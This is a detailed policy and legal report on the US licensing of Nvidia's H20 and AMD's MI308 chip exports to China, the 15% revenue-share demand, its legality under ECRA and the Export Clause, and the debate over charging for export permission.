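# The Nvidia H20 licenses and the 15% revenue-share deal: a precedent in US export control

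## How the H20 sales were stopped and reopened

In April 2025 the US government began to require export licenses for two artificial intelligence (AI) chips that American companies had made for the Chinese market. The chips were the H20 from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and the MI308 from its smaller rival Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). An export license is official permission to send a controlled item to a given buyer or country. The requirement stopped the sales. In July the government assured Nvidia that it would grant licenses, and in August President Donald Trump announced that the United States would take 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China. According to press reports, the same terms applied to AMD.

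For years the United States had allowed or refused chip exports on national security grounds without asking the exporter for a share of the revenue. The 15% deal therefore raised disputes about whether the law permitted such a payment and whether a government should charge for this kind of permission at all. Within months, a larger charge of 25% followed on the H200, a stronger Nvidia chip.

### Technical limits and the chips designed around them

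The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the export rules for goods with both civilian and military uses and decides on license applications. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). For advanced chips, BIS sets technical limits, such as how much a chip can compute or how fast it can exchange data with other chips. Chips above the limits need a license before they can go to China, while those below generally don't unless the buyer or intended use is separately restricted. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and people it considers security risks, and sales to them need a separate license.

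A license requirement is not quite a ban, because its effect depends largely on how BIS reviews applications. BIS can apply a presumption of denial, under which applications normally fail, or judge each case on its merits. Chips of the H200's class faced a presumption of denial for China until January 2026, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. BIS can therefore close or reopen a market while keeping the license requirement in place, as it did with the H20.

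Both the H20 and the MI308 exist because of where BIS set its export limits. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes two rounds of restrictions on Nvidia's chips. In October 2022 BIS restricted the A100 and H100, then Nvidia's main AI processors. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for China, with the speed of the link between chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In 2023 BIS restricted the A800 and H800 too, by setting new limits on a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, which is roughly its computing power relative to its size.

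Nvidia announced the H20 and two less powerful chips in November 2023. The H20 is a modified H100 with fewer processing cores, which brought its computing power under the new limits. It kept a fast type of memory that makes it well suited to inference, which is running an AI model after training. AMD took the same approach with the MI308. The Congressional Research Service says both companies calibrated their processors for China to fall just below the thresholds while still supporting AI development.

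### April 2025: the license requirement

The government told Nvidia on April 9, 2025 that the H20 now needed an export license. According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), filed with the US securities regulator six days later, the requirement covered China, Hong Kong and Macau, a further group of countries under US arms restrictions, and companies with headquarters or a parent company in any of these places. It applied to the H20 and to any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, and interconnect bandwidth is the speed at which it trades data with other chips. Nvidia had been able to preserve these strengths under the 2023 limits, which were based on computing power.

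The government's stated reason was that the chips might be sold for use in a Chinese supercomputer or diverted to one. A supercomputer joins many processors into one machine, so fast connections matter as much as the speed of any single chip. On April 14 the government added that the license requirement would remain in effect indefinitely.

AMD reported the same restriction on its MI308 and said it expected to apply for licenses but had no assurance of getting them. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* quotes an email from a Commerce Department spokesperson, who confirmed that the requirement covered the H20, the MI308 and their equivalents and tied it to a directive from Trump to protect national and economic security. Pressure for such a step had been building since the winter. Several members of Congress had asked for limits on the H20,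 and the AI company Anthropic had made a similar case to the White House in March. Howard Lutnick, then awaiting confirmation as commerce secretary, had testified in January that the United States should keep China from obtaining American technology that would advance its AI.

In their filings, Nvidia warned that the license requirement could lead to charges of up to about $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments, and AMD warned of charges of up to about $800 million. Nvidia's shares fell 6% on the news (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, Reuters). Nvidia eventually booked a smaller charge of $4.5 billion. In its results for the quarter that ended on April 27, Nvidia (2025) also reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales, about a tenth of its $44.1 billion revenue. The requirement therefore hit a product that was selling very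 well but had few obvious buyers outside China, the market Nvidia had designed it for.

### Lobbying and the July assurance

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, spent the next three months arguing against the restriction in public and in private. His main argument, which he made to members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee on May 1, was that limits on Nvidia would leave a gap for Huawei, the Chinese company that makes the competing Ascend chips, according to GuruFocus' *Nvidia Faces $5.5 Billion Hit as Huang Flags Huawei AI Challenge* (2025). Later that month, at the Computex trade fair in Taiwan, he called export control a failure and complained that the H20 write-off was as large as many semiconductor companies. In the transcript in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure*, he also praised Trump for ending the AI Diffusion Rule, a framework from the last days of the Biden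 administration that would have put most of the world under a licensing system for advanced chips. Huang was careful to direct his criticism at Biden officials, although the Trump administration had stopped the H20 sales.

It was less clear how Huang had used his access to the administration until December 2026, when two House committees released a transcript of his sworn testimony. He named Trump and Lutnick as his two primary contacts there (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*). The testimony does not establish which conversation changed the policy, but it shows that he dealt directly with the president and with the cabinet member responsible for BIS.

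In mid-July 2025, Nvidia announced on its blog that Huang had met Trump and other policymakers in Washington that month, that the company was applying to sell the H20 again, and that the government "has assured NVIDIA that licenses will be granted". Huang was in Beijing by July 15. After meeting the head of a Chinese trade promotion council, he told a television reporter that the United States had lifted its restrictions and that shipments would start soon, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*. This went further than Nvidia's statement. The license requirement was still in force, and Nvidia had only been promised approval of applications it was still filing. AMD reported a slightly weaker assurance, that the Commerce Department would review its applications.

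The government's reason for reversing itself is harder to document, but the reported explanation is trade. China had been holding back rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need, and the two countries were negotiating a truce in their tariff war. *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China* (Gordon, 2025), a Fortune article, presents the signal on the H20 as part of that truce. The Congressional Research Service describes a more specific exchange involving chip-design software. In July, BIS dropped its license requirement on the software after China agreed to resume licensing magnets for US firms. The Service lists the H20 approval separately, under August, with the 15% payment as its terms. Both moves came during the same negotiations, so a connection is plausible, but the exchange of magnets for software is better documented than any exchange of magnets for H20s.

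### August 2025: from 20% to 15%

Huang met Trump at the White House in early August, and on August 11 Trump gave reporters his account of how they had agreed on a payment. He said Huang had asked him to ease the restrictions so that Nvidia could sell the H20 in China, and he had replied, "I want you to pay us as a country something", because he was giving Nvidia a release. Trump said he asked for 20% and Huang negotiated it down to 15%. He also called the H20 obsolete, which critics of the sales disputed.

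Ruwitch (2025), in the NPR report *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip*, shows how much of this rested on the president's word. Nvidia said only that it follows the rules the government sets for its participation in world markets, and its spokesperson did not confirm the 15% figure. Trump did not mention AMD. The Financial Times and other outlets, citing unnamed sources, reported that AMD would hand over the same share of its MI308 revenue. AMD did not immediately respond to NPR's request for comment.

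Timothy Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, also described the bargaining when he testified under oath to congressional investigators on December 2, 2026. He said that Trump "was casting around", asking what would happen if he added a fee of 5, 10, 15 or 25%, and that Huang's part was to explain how each would affect the business. *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding) quotes the exchange. Teter's account sounds less like haggling than Trump's does, and it doesn't include the 20% that Trump remembered. The two accounts may not cover the same conversation, though. Teter's 25% could belong to the later talks about the H200, in which Trump opened at 50% and settled on 25%, according to Huang's testimony as reported in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026). The H20 fee's move from 20% to 15% still rests on Trump's account.

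The first licenses also date from August. Fortune (2025) put the start of licensing in July, but Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its February 2026 annual report, and the Congressional Research Service both give August. That month also fits better with Nvidia's mid-August statement to NPR that it had not shipped H20s to China for months. The licenses allowed Nvidia to send only certain H20 products to certain customers based in China, and each further buyer would need approval.

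### China's response and the sales that followed

By then the obstacle to sales had shifted from the US government to the Chinese government. In July, Chinese regulators had met Nvidia's representatives to ask whether the H20 had "backdoors", hidden features that would let an outsider reach or control the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contain any. US officials and lawmakers who wanted to stop chip smuggling had been discussing ways to build tracking or shut-off functions into exported chips, and Gordon links the regulators' questions to this American talk of backdoors and kill switches.

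In August, Bloomberg and the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials were pressing local companies, especially those with government ties, to stop buying Nvidia chips. These reports relied on unnamed sources, whereas Nvidia had responded publicly to the July meeting. In September, China's market regulator announced that Nvidia had violated the conditions under which China approved its purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020. Those conditions require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors, and Chinese officials had already been asking whether a company that obeys US export controls is discriminating against Chinese buyers.

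Analysts interpret the Chinese government's aims in two ways. Gordon stresses its interest in domestic suppliers. The Ascend and other Chinese chips were catching up with what the United States allowed Nvidia to sell, and each H20 order not placed was a possible order for a Chinese company. The Congressional Research Service puts more weight on leverage. It suggests that China could use its security complaints to press for technical disclosures and for chips better than the H20. It also notes reports that China was asking the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component that Chinese chipmakers lack. China could pursue both aims, at least for a while, by building up its own industry while holding out for better chips. Either aim was a reason to discourage H20 purchases.

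Nvidia shipped no H20s to customers in China in the quarter that ended in July, and it left them out of its forecast for the next quarter. In late August, its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that H20s could bring in as much as $5 billion that quarter if geopolitical issues receded. Sales under the licenses totaled about $50 million, according to Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of the company's November 2025 quarterly filing. Kress said that large purchase orders never materialized, and TrendForce, citing CNBC, reports that she blamed geopolitical tensions and growing competition.

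In the annual report of February 2026, the total was only slightly higher, at about $60 million. That is a little over 1% of the $4.6 billion of H20s that Nvidia sold in the quarter when the restriction arrived. A 15% share would be $9 million, and Teter testified that Nvidia paid none of it. In its outlook of August 2026, a year after the first licenses, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-center processors in China for the following quarter.

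## What the 15% payment was and whether the law allowed it

Trump announced the 15% payment to reporters before the government had put any of it into a rule. Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* reports that the announcement surprised officials at BIS, and that some career employees, including lawyers, learned of it from the news. One BIS official said the licenses did not list the payment as a condition. If that is right, Nvidia and AMD could comply with every term of their licenses without paying.

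Nvidia's filings with the securities regulator fit this account. The company carefully described the payment as something officials expected, not as a debt. In its quarterly report of August 2025, Nvidia (2025) wrote that US officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15% of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, but that the government had published no regulation requiring it. Kress used nearly the same words on Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

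In its November quarterly report, Nvidia (2025) put the expected share at "15% or more" and applied it to licensed sales of "our products", whereas in August it had mentioned only the H20. Officials had apparently begun to talk about higher rates and other chips some weeks before Trump opened the H200 to licensed sale. There was still no regulation. In a filing quoted by Fortune (2025), Nvidia also warned investors that any request for a share of its revenue "may subject us to litigation", raise its costs and help competitors that had no such arrangement.

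Nvidia did not publicly explain its response to the demand until more than a year later, through the testimony of Teter, its general counsel. Two House committees interviewed him under oath and released the transcript on December 7, 2026, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026). Teter testified that the administration had expressed "an intent or expectation" that Nvidia would pay. He said he had replied that it would not, "because there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing", and he cited ECRA and the Constitution. Gooding reports that he said "we didn't pay any 15 percent" on the few H20s that Nvidia shipped.

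Teter had a reason to give this answer, since no general counsel wants to tell Congress that his company paid a charge he thought unlawful. But he gave it under oath, and it is consistent with the 2025 filings. Before the interview, the White House had sent his lawyers an instruction about executive privilege, the president's claim to keep some communications confidential, but Teter said it had not limited his answers. His testimony also explains Nvidia's public statement in August 2025 that it follows the rules the government sets. The government had set no rule about the 15%, so the statement did not commit Nvidia to paying it.

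AMD was more accommodating in public. In December 2025 its chief executive, Lisa Su, said at a Wired event in San Francisco that AMD had licenses to ship some MI308 chips to China and was ready to pay the 15% if it shipped them, according to investingLive (2025). No public evidence shows whether AMD paid. It is also unclear how it would have paid, because there was no regulation to set a due date or define which revenue counted.

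### The ban on license fees

Section 4815(c) of ECRA bars the government from charging any fee "in connection with" a company's filing of an export license application or the government's handling and review of it.

Whether a share of sales revenue is a "fee" in this sense is debatable. Vivian Dong, a former litigator who is now programs director at the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, argues in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026) that it is. Dong reasons that the payment was connected with the applications because it applied to the sales that the licenses authorized. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing at the Commerce Department under President Biden, also pointed to the ban. She told Export Compliance Daily that the legal authority was murky "even if these are side deals outside the licensing process".

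A government lawyer could answer that Congress meant only to stop BIS from charging for handling applications. The 15% would come due later, when the chips were sold, so a company would owe nothing if BIS rejected its application or if it got a license but never found a buyer.

The narrow reading is possible, but it would have the odd result that Congress forbade BIS to charge $200 for opening a file while leaving it free to charge $150 million for approving the sale. The phrase "in connection with" is also broader than the cost of processing, and Trump had tied the payment to the release he was giving Nvidia.

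If the government established that the 15% is not a fee, the payment would look like a tax, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Dong relies on *National Cable Television Association v. United States*, a 1974 case about charges on cable television systems, in which the Supreme Court distinguished fees that cover the cost of a specific service from charges that raise general revenue. Trump said he wanted Nvidia to "pay us as a country something", which is hard to describe as recovering BIS's costs.

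Dong calls the payment a fee under ECRA and a tax under the Constitution. The two labels are in some tension but compatible, because a ban on fees for licenses can sensibly cover any charge for a license, including one so large and so loosely tied to costs that a court would treat it as a tax.

### The Export Clause and the user-fee test

Congress could amend ECRA to allow revenue shares, but the Export Clause of the Constitution binds Congress too: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Southern delegates insisted on the clause at the Constitutional Convention of 1787 because their states depended on selling crops abroad, and they feared that a northern majority in Congress would tax those crops.

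Two modern Supreme Court decisions show how strictly the Court applies the Export Clause. *United States v. IBM* (1996) concerned a 4% federal tax on insurance premiums paid to certain foreign insurers. IBM had bought such insurance for goods it was shipping to its subsidiaries abroad, and it sued for a refund. The government argued that the clause should allow a general tax that does not single out exports, but the Court held that Congress may not apply even a general tax to goods in the course of export. The premium tax did not pay for any service to IBM, so the Court did not have to decide whether it was a tax or a user fee.

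That question decided *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998). The charge was the harbor maintenance tax, which took 0.125% of the value of cargo at American ports and went into a fund for harbor maintenance. A shoe exporter sought a refund, and the government argued that the tax was a user fee for a service that exporters plainly used. The Court unanimously ruled for the exporter. It accepted that the government may charge exporters for services, but held that the charge must fairly match their use of them. Cargo value is a poor measure of that use, which depends more on the ship's size, its time in port and the dredging it needs.

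The Court compared the harbor tax with a charge it had upheld in *Pace v. Burgess* (1876). Tobacco for export was exempt from the federal tobacco tax, but each package had to carry a stamp so that nobody could sell it untaxed at home. The exporter paid a small fixed price for the stamp, whatever the quantity or value of the tobacco inside. This was payment for a service, because the stamp let the exporter use the exemption.

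To apply the same test to the 15% payment, suppose Nvidia sells $1 billion of H20s under its licenses, so the government receives $150 million. Officials spend 1,000 hours reviewing the applications at $200 an hour, or $200,000 in total. These review costs are invented, but the actual costs would have to be 750 times higher to equal the payment. If the price of the chips doubled while the buyers and the number of chips stayed the same, the review would still take 1,000 hours, but the payment would rise to $300 million. A user fee could reflect any extra time needed to check a doubtful buyer or a complicated order, but the price of the chips has almost no effect on that time. The harbor tax, which failed the test, would have come to only $1.25 million on $1 billion of goods.

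Lower courts apply the test similarly. In *Trafigura Trading LLC v. United States*, a case about a charge on exported crude oil, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit considered whether the charge depended on the quantity or value of the exports and how closely it was connected to government services. Dong concludes that the revenue share fails on both counts.

It is less certain that the Export Clause covers the H20 at all. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips, and they can travel from Taiwan to China without entering the United States, so they may not count as articles "exported from any State". Dong acknowledges that some cases limit the clause to goods that leave from American soil, and that the Supreme Court has not squarely decided the point. This uncertainty weakens the Export Clause objection to the H20 payment, even though the payment would almost certainly fail the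 user-fee test. The clause applies more clearly to the H200, which has to pass through the United States on its way to China. ECRA's fee ban applies to the license application, so it holds whatever route the chips take.

### Consent and the power to refuse

All these objections depend on the premise that the government imposed the payment. One defense is that it did not, because the companies agreed to pay. Companies routinely make contracts with the government, and a tax is normally compulsory. Peter Harrell, a National Security Council official under Biden and a critic of the deal, told Export Compliance Daily that he did not expect Nvidia or AMD to sue, because they had agreed to it.

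Under this defense, it is hard to say what Nvidia would have been paying for. If it was paying for the license, the payment was a charge for a license, which ECRA forbids. If it was not, Nvidia got nothing in return, and the payment was a gift that it could withhold without consequences. Because the license terms do not include the 15%, the government can say that the license did not depend on payment, but it also has nothing to enforce.

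Teter's testimony further weakens the defense, at least for Nvidia, because a contract needs two willing parties and by his account Nvidia refused. AMD is the better example of consent because Su was ready to pay, although AMD may have felt it had little choice because it needed a license.

The other defense is that nobody has a right to an export license. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea, the Supreme Court held that no individual has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. Defenders argue that if the government may refuse a license outright, it may also grant one at a price, since the exporter is better off than after a refusal and can turn the offer down.

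This argument is hard to reconcile with ECRA, although it has force as common sense. BIS already had wide discretion to refuse licenses when Congress banned fees for them, so the ban would have no purpose if the power to refuse included the power to charge. *Buttfield* also concerned Congress's power over foreign trade, and the president and BIS can use only the part of that power that Congress has given them. BIS can attach conditions that serve the aims of export control, such as limits on who may use a chip, but a payment to the Treasury does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese military.

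Courts have also rejected similar reasoning in other areas of constitutional law. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a Florida agency would approve a landowner's building project only if he gave up more of his land or paid for work on wetlands elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that a demand for money in return for a land-use permit must be related to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. That rule protects owners from having their property taken without compensation, and the Court has not extended it to export licenses. Still, the case shows that discretion over a permit does not by itself let the government demand any payment it chooses.

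### Who could sue, and why the companies did not need to

A plaintiff would first have to persuade a court to hear the case. ECRA exempts BIS from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing federal agencies. Dong identifies two ways around this exemption. First, courts can still intervene when an agency plainly violates a specific and mandatory statutory prohibition, and few such prohibitions are more specific than the fee ban. Plaintiffs in two earlier cases against BIS had no comparable provision to cite. Second, ECRA still allows constitutional claims. The government would probably ask for deference on national security, but a court could rule on the payment without second-guessing BIS's judgment about the chip.

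The plaintiff would also need standing. That means showing a concrete injury that the challenged action caused and that a ruling would remedy. Dong's analysis casts the net wide by starting from the licenses rather than the payment. Trump's remarks suggest that he would not have allowed the licenses without the 15%. On that view, anyone the licenses harm can trace the harm to the unlawful condition. The possible plaintiffs include:

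- companies that sell competing chips in China, such as Huawei;
- cloud providers that rent computing power to Chinese customers, who would need less of it if they could buy chips;
- AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Chinese competitors would get more computing power;
- American chip buyers who face higher prices or longer waits because of Chinese demand.

This reasoning, which Dong published in January 2026, became less convincing after Teter testified. Nvidia received licenses, refused to pay and shipped chips anyway. That suggests the licenses did not really depend on the money, whatever Trump said, and the causal argument requires that they did. The remedy is also uncertain. A court could strike down the payment but leave the licenses in force, and a competitor would then face the same H20 sales as before. Those sales were small, so a large injury would also be hard to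 prove.

Chinese buyers and American states have a different claim, because their injury would come from the payment itself. A Chinese company could argue that Nvidia had passed the 15% on in its prices. Dong thinks such a suit very unlikely, since Chinese buyers would rather pay more than risk their access to the chips. A state could argue that the payment reduced the profits it taxes. Most states tax a company on its total net income multiplied by the share of its sales made in the state. If Nvidia paid $150 million to the federal government and could not recover it from customers, a state with a 9% tax rate and a tenth of Nvidia's sales would lose $1.35 million, a small but definite injury. However, no state has lost revenue this way, because Nvidia paid nothing.

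The chip companies were the obvious plaintiffs, but they had little to gain from suing. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the restriction arrived. A 15% share of that would have been $690 million, leaving Nvidia $3.9 billion that it could not earn without licenses. A lawsuit could also have annoyed the officials who would decide on its next license applications. At the August press conference, Trump said he expected Huang to come back to discuss a weakened version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newer and more powerful line of chips.

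Nvidia could also keep the licenses and not pay, which was cheaper than suing. IBM and United States Shoe sued to recover money the government had already collected. Nvidia had no money to recover and, with no regulation in force, no order to challenge. A lawsuit might only have prompted the government to write a proper rule.

Harrell expected other exporters would eventually sue if export fees became a regular practice. Five months after Trump's announcement, Dong was still calling for someone to bring the first case.

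## The dispute over charging for permission to export

Because nobody sued, the argument over the 15% deal took place mostly among officials, members of Congress and policy analysts. They often argued about two questions at once: whether Nvidia should sell the H20 to China at all, and whether the government should take money for allowing it. A person can favor the sales and still oppose the payment. William Reinsch, a trade specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, separates the two questions in CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*.

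### What the H20 can do

The most detailed case against the chip came from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that called for a halt to H20 exports in April 2025, just before Nvidia disclosed the license requirement. Its researchers compared the H20 with the restricted H100. The H100 is much better for pre-training, the first and heaviest stage of building a model, but the H20 is about 20% faster at inference, when a model generates text. Inference requires reading the model's stored parameters from memory repeatedly, so fast memory can matter more than raw computing power. The research firm SemiAnalysis published the 20% figure in November 2023, before the chip was in wide use.

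When BIS wrote its limits, inference mattered mainly for running finished models. By 2025 developers also relied on it to build new ones. They used models to generate training data and used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 also do much of their computing while answering. A chip that is slow at pre-training can therefore still help a company develop better models.

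The quantities were also large. The Institute for Progress cited reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s. At about $12,000 each, that is some 1.3 million chips, more than China already had. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, reportedly reached about 60% of the H100's speed at inference, and Huawei had stockpiled parts for only about a million of them.

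The institute also argued that the orders probably broke a rule against supplying Chinese supercomputers. The rule covers any system that can perform 200 petaflops (200 quadrillion calculations a second) at a set level of precision within 41,600 cubic feet. The institute put that limit at about 2,700 H20s, so the three buyers would have needed almost 500 separate clusters to stay below it. It suspected that Tencent had already exceeded the limit. It calculated that training Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model on fewer than 2,700 H20s would have taken four to nine months, whereas DeepSeek had trained a model of similar size in less than two.

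This evidence is circumstantial. The Tencent instructions that mention H20s cover only fine-tuning, the adjustment of a model after its main training, although the Institute for Progress also cited an outside analysis in support. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) gave the claim more prominence in a July 18 letter from its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, to Lutnick. Moolenaar wrote that Tencent had "almost certainly" used a cluster above the limit, but his source was the institute, so the letter adds no independent evidence.

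Moolenaar also put the limit at roughly 4,550 chips. The difference seems to come from which figure is used for the H20's speed. The chip runs at 44 teraflops (trillion calculations a second) in standard 32-bit arithmetic and 74 in a less precise format for AI work. Dividing 200 petaflops by 44 teraflops gives Moolenaar's number. With that many chips, Tencent could have trained the model in about two and a half to five months without breaking the rule, so the case against the company is weaker than it appears in the letter.

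Moolenaar was more persuasive in arguing that the H20 should be compared with chips that Chinese companies can buy at home in large numbers. Most of the discussion that July compared it with better American chips. A Commerce Department official had told Congress in June that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, less than a sixth of the number of H20s in the reported orders.

### The case for selling it

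Administration officials mostly described the H20 as old. In July, Lutnick told an interviewer that the United States did not sell China its best or second-best chips, and called the H20 "the fourth-best chip", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia's chips to China*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent placed it "four, five, six levels down the chip stack". Both men ranked the H20 against other American products, and both could be right even if China had nothing as good.

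Trump defended the deal by calling the H20 obsolete and saying that China already had it in a "different form, a different name". *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) gives this some support, reporting that Huawei's Ascend chips compare favorably with those Nvidia sells in China. But comparing individual chips doesn't account for how many Huawei can make. Chinese companies would also have had little reason to order $16 billion of H20s if equally good local chips had been plentiful.

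A more serious argument concerns what China does when it cannot buy American chips. Huang had warned that a ban would hand the market to Huawei. Lutnick said bluntly that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning Nvidia's chips and the software written for them. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump’s chip deal sets new pay-to-play precedent for U.S. exporters* (2025), James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis compared the situation to 5G mobile networks, saying that Western companies once led in telecom equipment but lost that lead to Huawei. Reinsch adds that sales in China would help American companies pay to develop their next products.

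Gregory Allen, who studies AI policy at CSIS, disputed most of this shortly before news of the 15% deal broke. Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Have Helped Nvidia Stay Ahead of Chinese, Researcher Says* quotes him as saying it was "crystal clear" that the best Chinese AI companies thought H20s would help them. He pointed out that Washington had not sold computers to the Soviet space program during the Cold War. He also argued that the controls had protected Nvidia. Before the United States restricted any of Nvidia's exports, China had told its agencies and many state companies to drop foreign technology within three years. Huawei was ready to take over that business until American controls cut it off from its manufacturer, TSMC.

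In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his later testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Allen develops the point with other industries. China came to dominate solar cells and grew strong in electric cars, although the United States did not restrict exports in either field. Allen concedes that American controls made China's leaders more determined to become self-sufficient in chips, but he denies that selling more would now change their minds. He asks whether anyone would expect sales of American nuclear submarines to make China give up building its own. The comparison is a better reply to the claim that sales weaken a rival's resolve than to Lutnick's argument, because submarines do not come with a large body of software that keeps customers from switching.

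Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, also doubted that access to American chips would slow China's own program. Reinsch thought neither side's policy would change China's plans, though widespread sales might make American technology the standard elsewhere.

Nvidia sold only about $60 million of H20s under the licenses. At the institute's price that is around 5,000 chips, too few to transform Chinese AI or make anyone dependent on Nvidia, so the sales did little to test either prediction. Bessent took China's campaign against the H20 as a sign that its leaders feared Nvidia would become the standard there. If he was right, the campaign also made the dependence he hoped for much harder to achieve.

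### The objections to taking the money

People who disagreed about the chip could still agree that the payment was wrong. Stephen Olson, a trade analyst at a research institute in Singapore, told Bloomberg it was "the monetization of US trade policy", according to Newser's *US Strikes an Unprecedented Deal Over Chip Sales to China*. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on Moolenaar's committee, said that dangerous sales should be prohibited, not used to raise money. He said the deal signaled to China and America's allies that security principles were "negotiable for the right fee". Liza Tobin, a former China director on the National Security Council under Trump and Biden, said the government was putting the restrictions "up for sale".

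Peter Harrell, the former Biden official, was more worried about the deal's effect on decisions inside the government than about the message it sent. He told Export Compliance Daily that it created "perverse budgetary incentives" for agencies to approve harmful exports "because they want the cash". In an NPR interview, WHQR's *A look at the deal to allow Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025), he said officials had traditionally asked only whether an export would hurt national security, or would help American industry without hurting security. With a revenue share, they would also know how much money the government would lose by refusing the export.

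If the license requirement had not interrupted its sales, Nvidia would have sold about $7.1 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, and 15% of that is about $1.1 billion. *‘Export control’ decisions ought to be made on ‘national security’ grounds* (Gresser, 2025) reports that BIS decided 37,943 license applications in fiscal year 2023, covering $26.7 billion of exports. A year of H20 sales at the April 2025 quarter's rate would have exceeded that total, at $28.4 billion.

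Harrell's argument needs one adjustment because BIS had no obvious way to keep the money. Bessent said it could help pay down the national debt, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Is Open to Discussing Use of Nvidia Chips With China* (2025). A licensing officer would therefore gain nothing from approving a license. Pressure to approve licenses would more likely come from the president, who had negotiated the percentage himself and could present the revenue as an achievement.

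Gresser, a former US trade official now at the Progressive Policy Institute, points out that a government that collects from one exporter also has a reason to ask others for money, and could withhold approval of a safe product until the company pays. Thea Kendler similarly feared a process that would not treat all companies equally. Neither clearly happened with the H20, since Nvidia got its licenses without paying. But those licenses covered so few sales that they are weak evidence of how officials would behave with a billion dollars at stake.

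### Credibility with allies

The United States cannot by itself keep advanced chips from China. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea make equipment and components that chip factories need, and the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, come from the Dutch company ASML. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Egan and colleagues, 2025), Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security argued that controls on American chips would be largely redundant if China could buy those machines and make its own chips. Washington had asked its allies to accept lost sales for a shared security goal, but it was now letting its own companies sell to China and asking for a share of the proceeds.

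Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) makes much the same argument, although it does not expect the H20 or MI308 to change China's prospects in AI. It argues that the deal itself was harmful because American officials would find it harder to ask allies for costly restrictions on security grounds after treating their own restrictions as negotiable.

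Some of this damage, if it occurred, came before the payment. In July, after the government had promised licenses but before Trump mentioned 15%, Divyansh Kaushik of the consulting firm Beacon Global Strategies was worried about talks with the Dutch and Japanese. In Export Compliance Daily's *US Approvals of H20 Chips Seen as Hurting Export Control Talks*, he says that allies asked to match American controls might reply that the United States could drop its own the next day for a better trade deal. The payment gave allies a further reason for suspicion, because the US government would now profit directly from sales to China. All three analysts were making predictions, and none named an ally that had loosened a control because of the H20.

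### Whether a small risk could justify the charge

Bessent answered the critics on Bloomberg TV on August 13. Export Compliance Daily's *Bessent* (2025) reports that when the interviewer asked about "putting a price" on national security, he replied, "There are no national security concerns here." He said that the government would not sell China its advanced chips, and that the deal let Nvidia expand there while the taxpayer got a share.

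If Bessent was wrong and the H20 was dangerous, the payment did not make it any safer, which is why Chatham House called the decision "all-in or all-out". A charge might reduce chip sales by raising the price, as a tobacco tax does with cigarettes. But Harrell thought Nvidia's profit on the H20 was high enough to absorb the 15%, and Egan had read that Nvidia was already discounting its chips in China to win customers.

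If Bessent was right that the H20 was harmless, it is hard to see why Nvidia needed a license. The government kept the requirement after he said this, although it could have dropped it, as BIS had done with chip-design software. A license can still be useful for a mostly harmless product, because it lets BIS check for the few buyers who might misuse it. That would justify examining the customers, but not taking 15% of the revenue from approved sales.

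Most real licensing decisions fall between these two cases. Gresser describes officials weighing how much a refusal would slow an adversary, whether it would push that adversary to develop its own technology, and how much the lost sales would hurt American research. They may reasonably accept a small risk for a larger benefit. Even Moolenaar proposed a limit that would have let China buy chips slightly better than its own chipmakers could then produce. The American Action Forum's *Trump's Political Tax on Nvidia Chips to China* accepts that reversing the H20 ban could be justified as policy, but argues that the payment casts doubt on the security reasoning.

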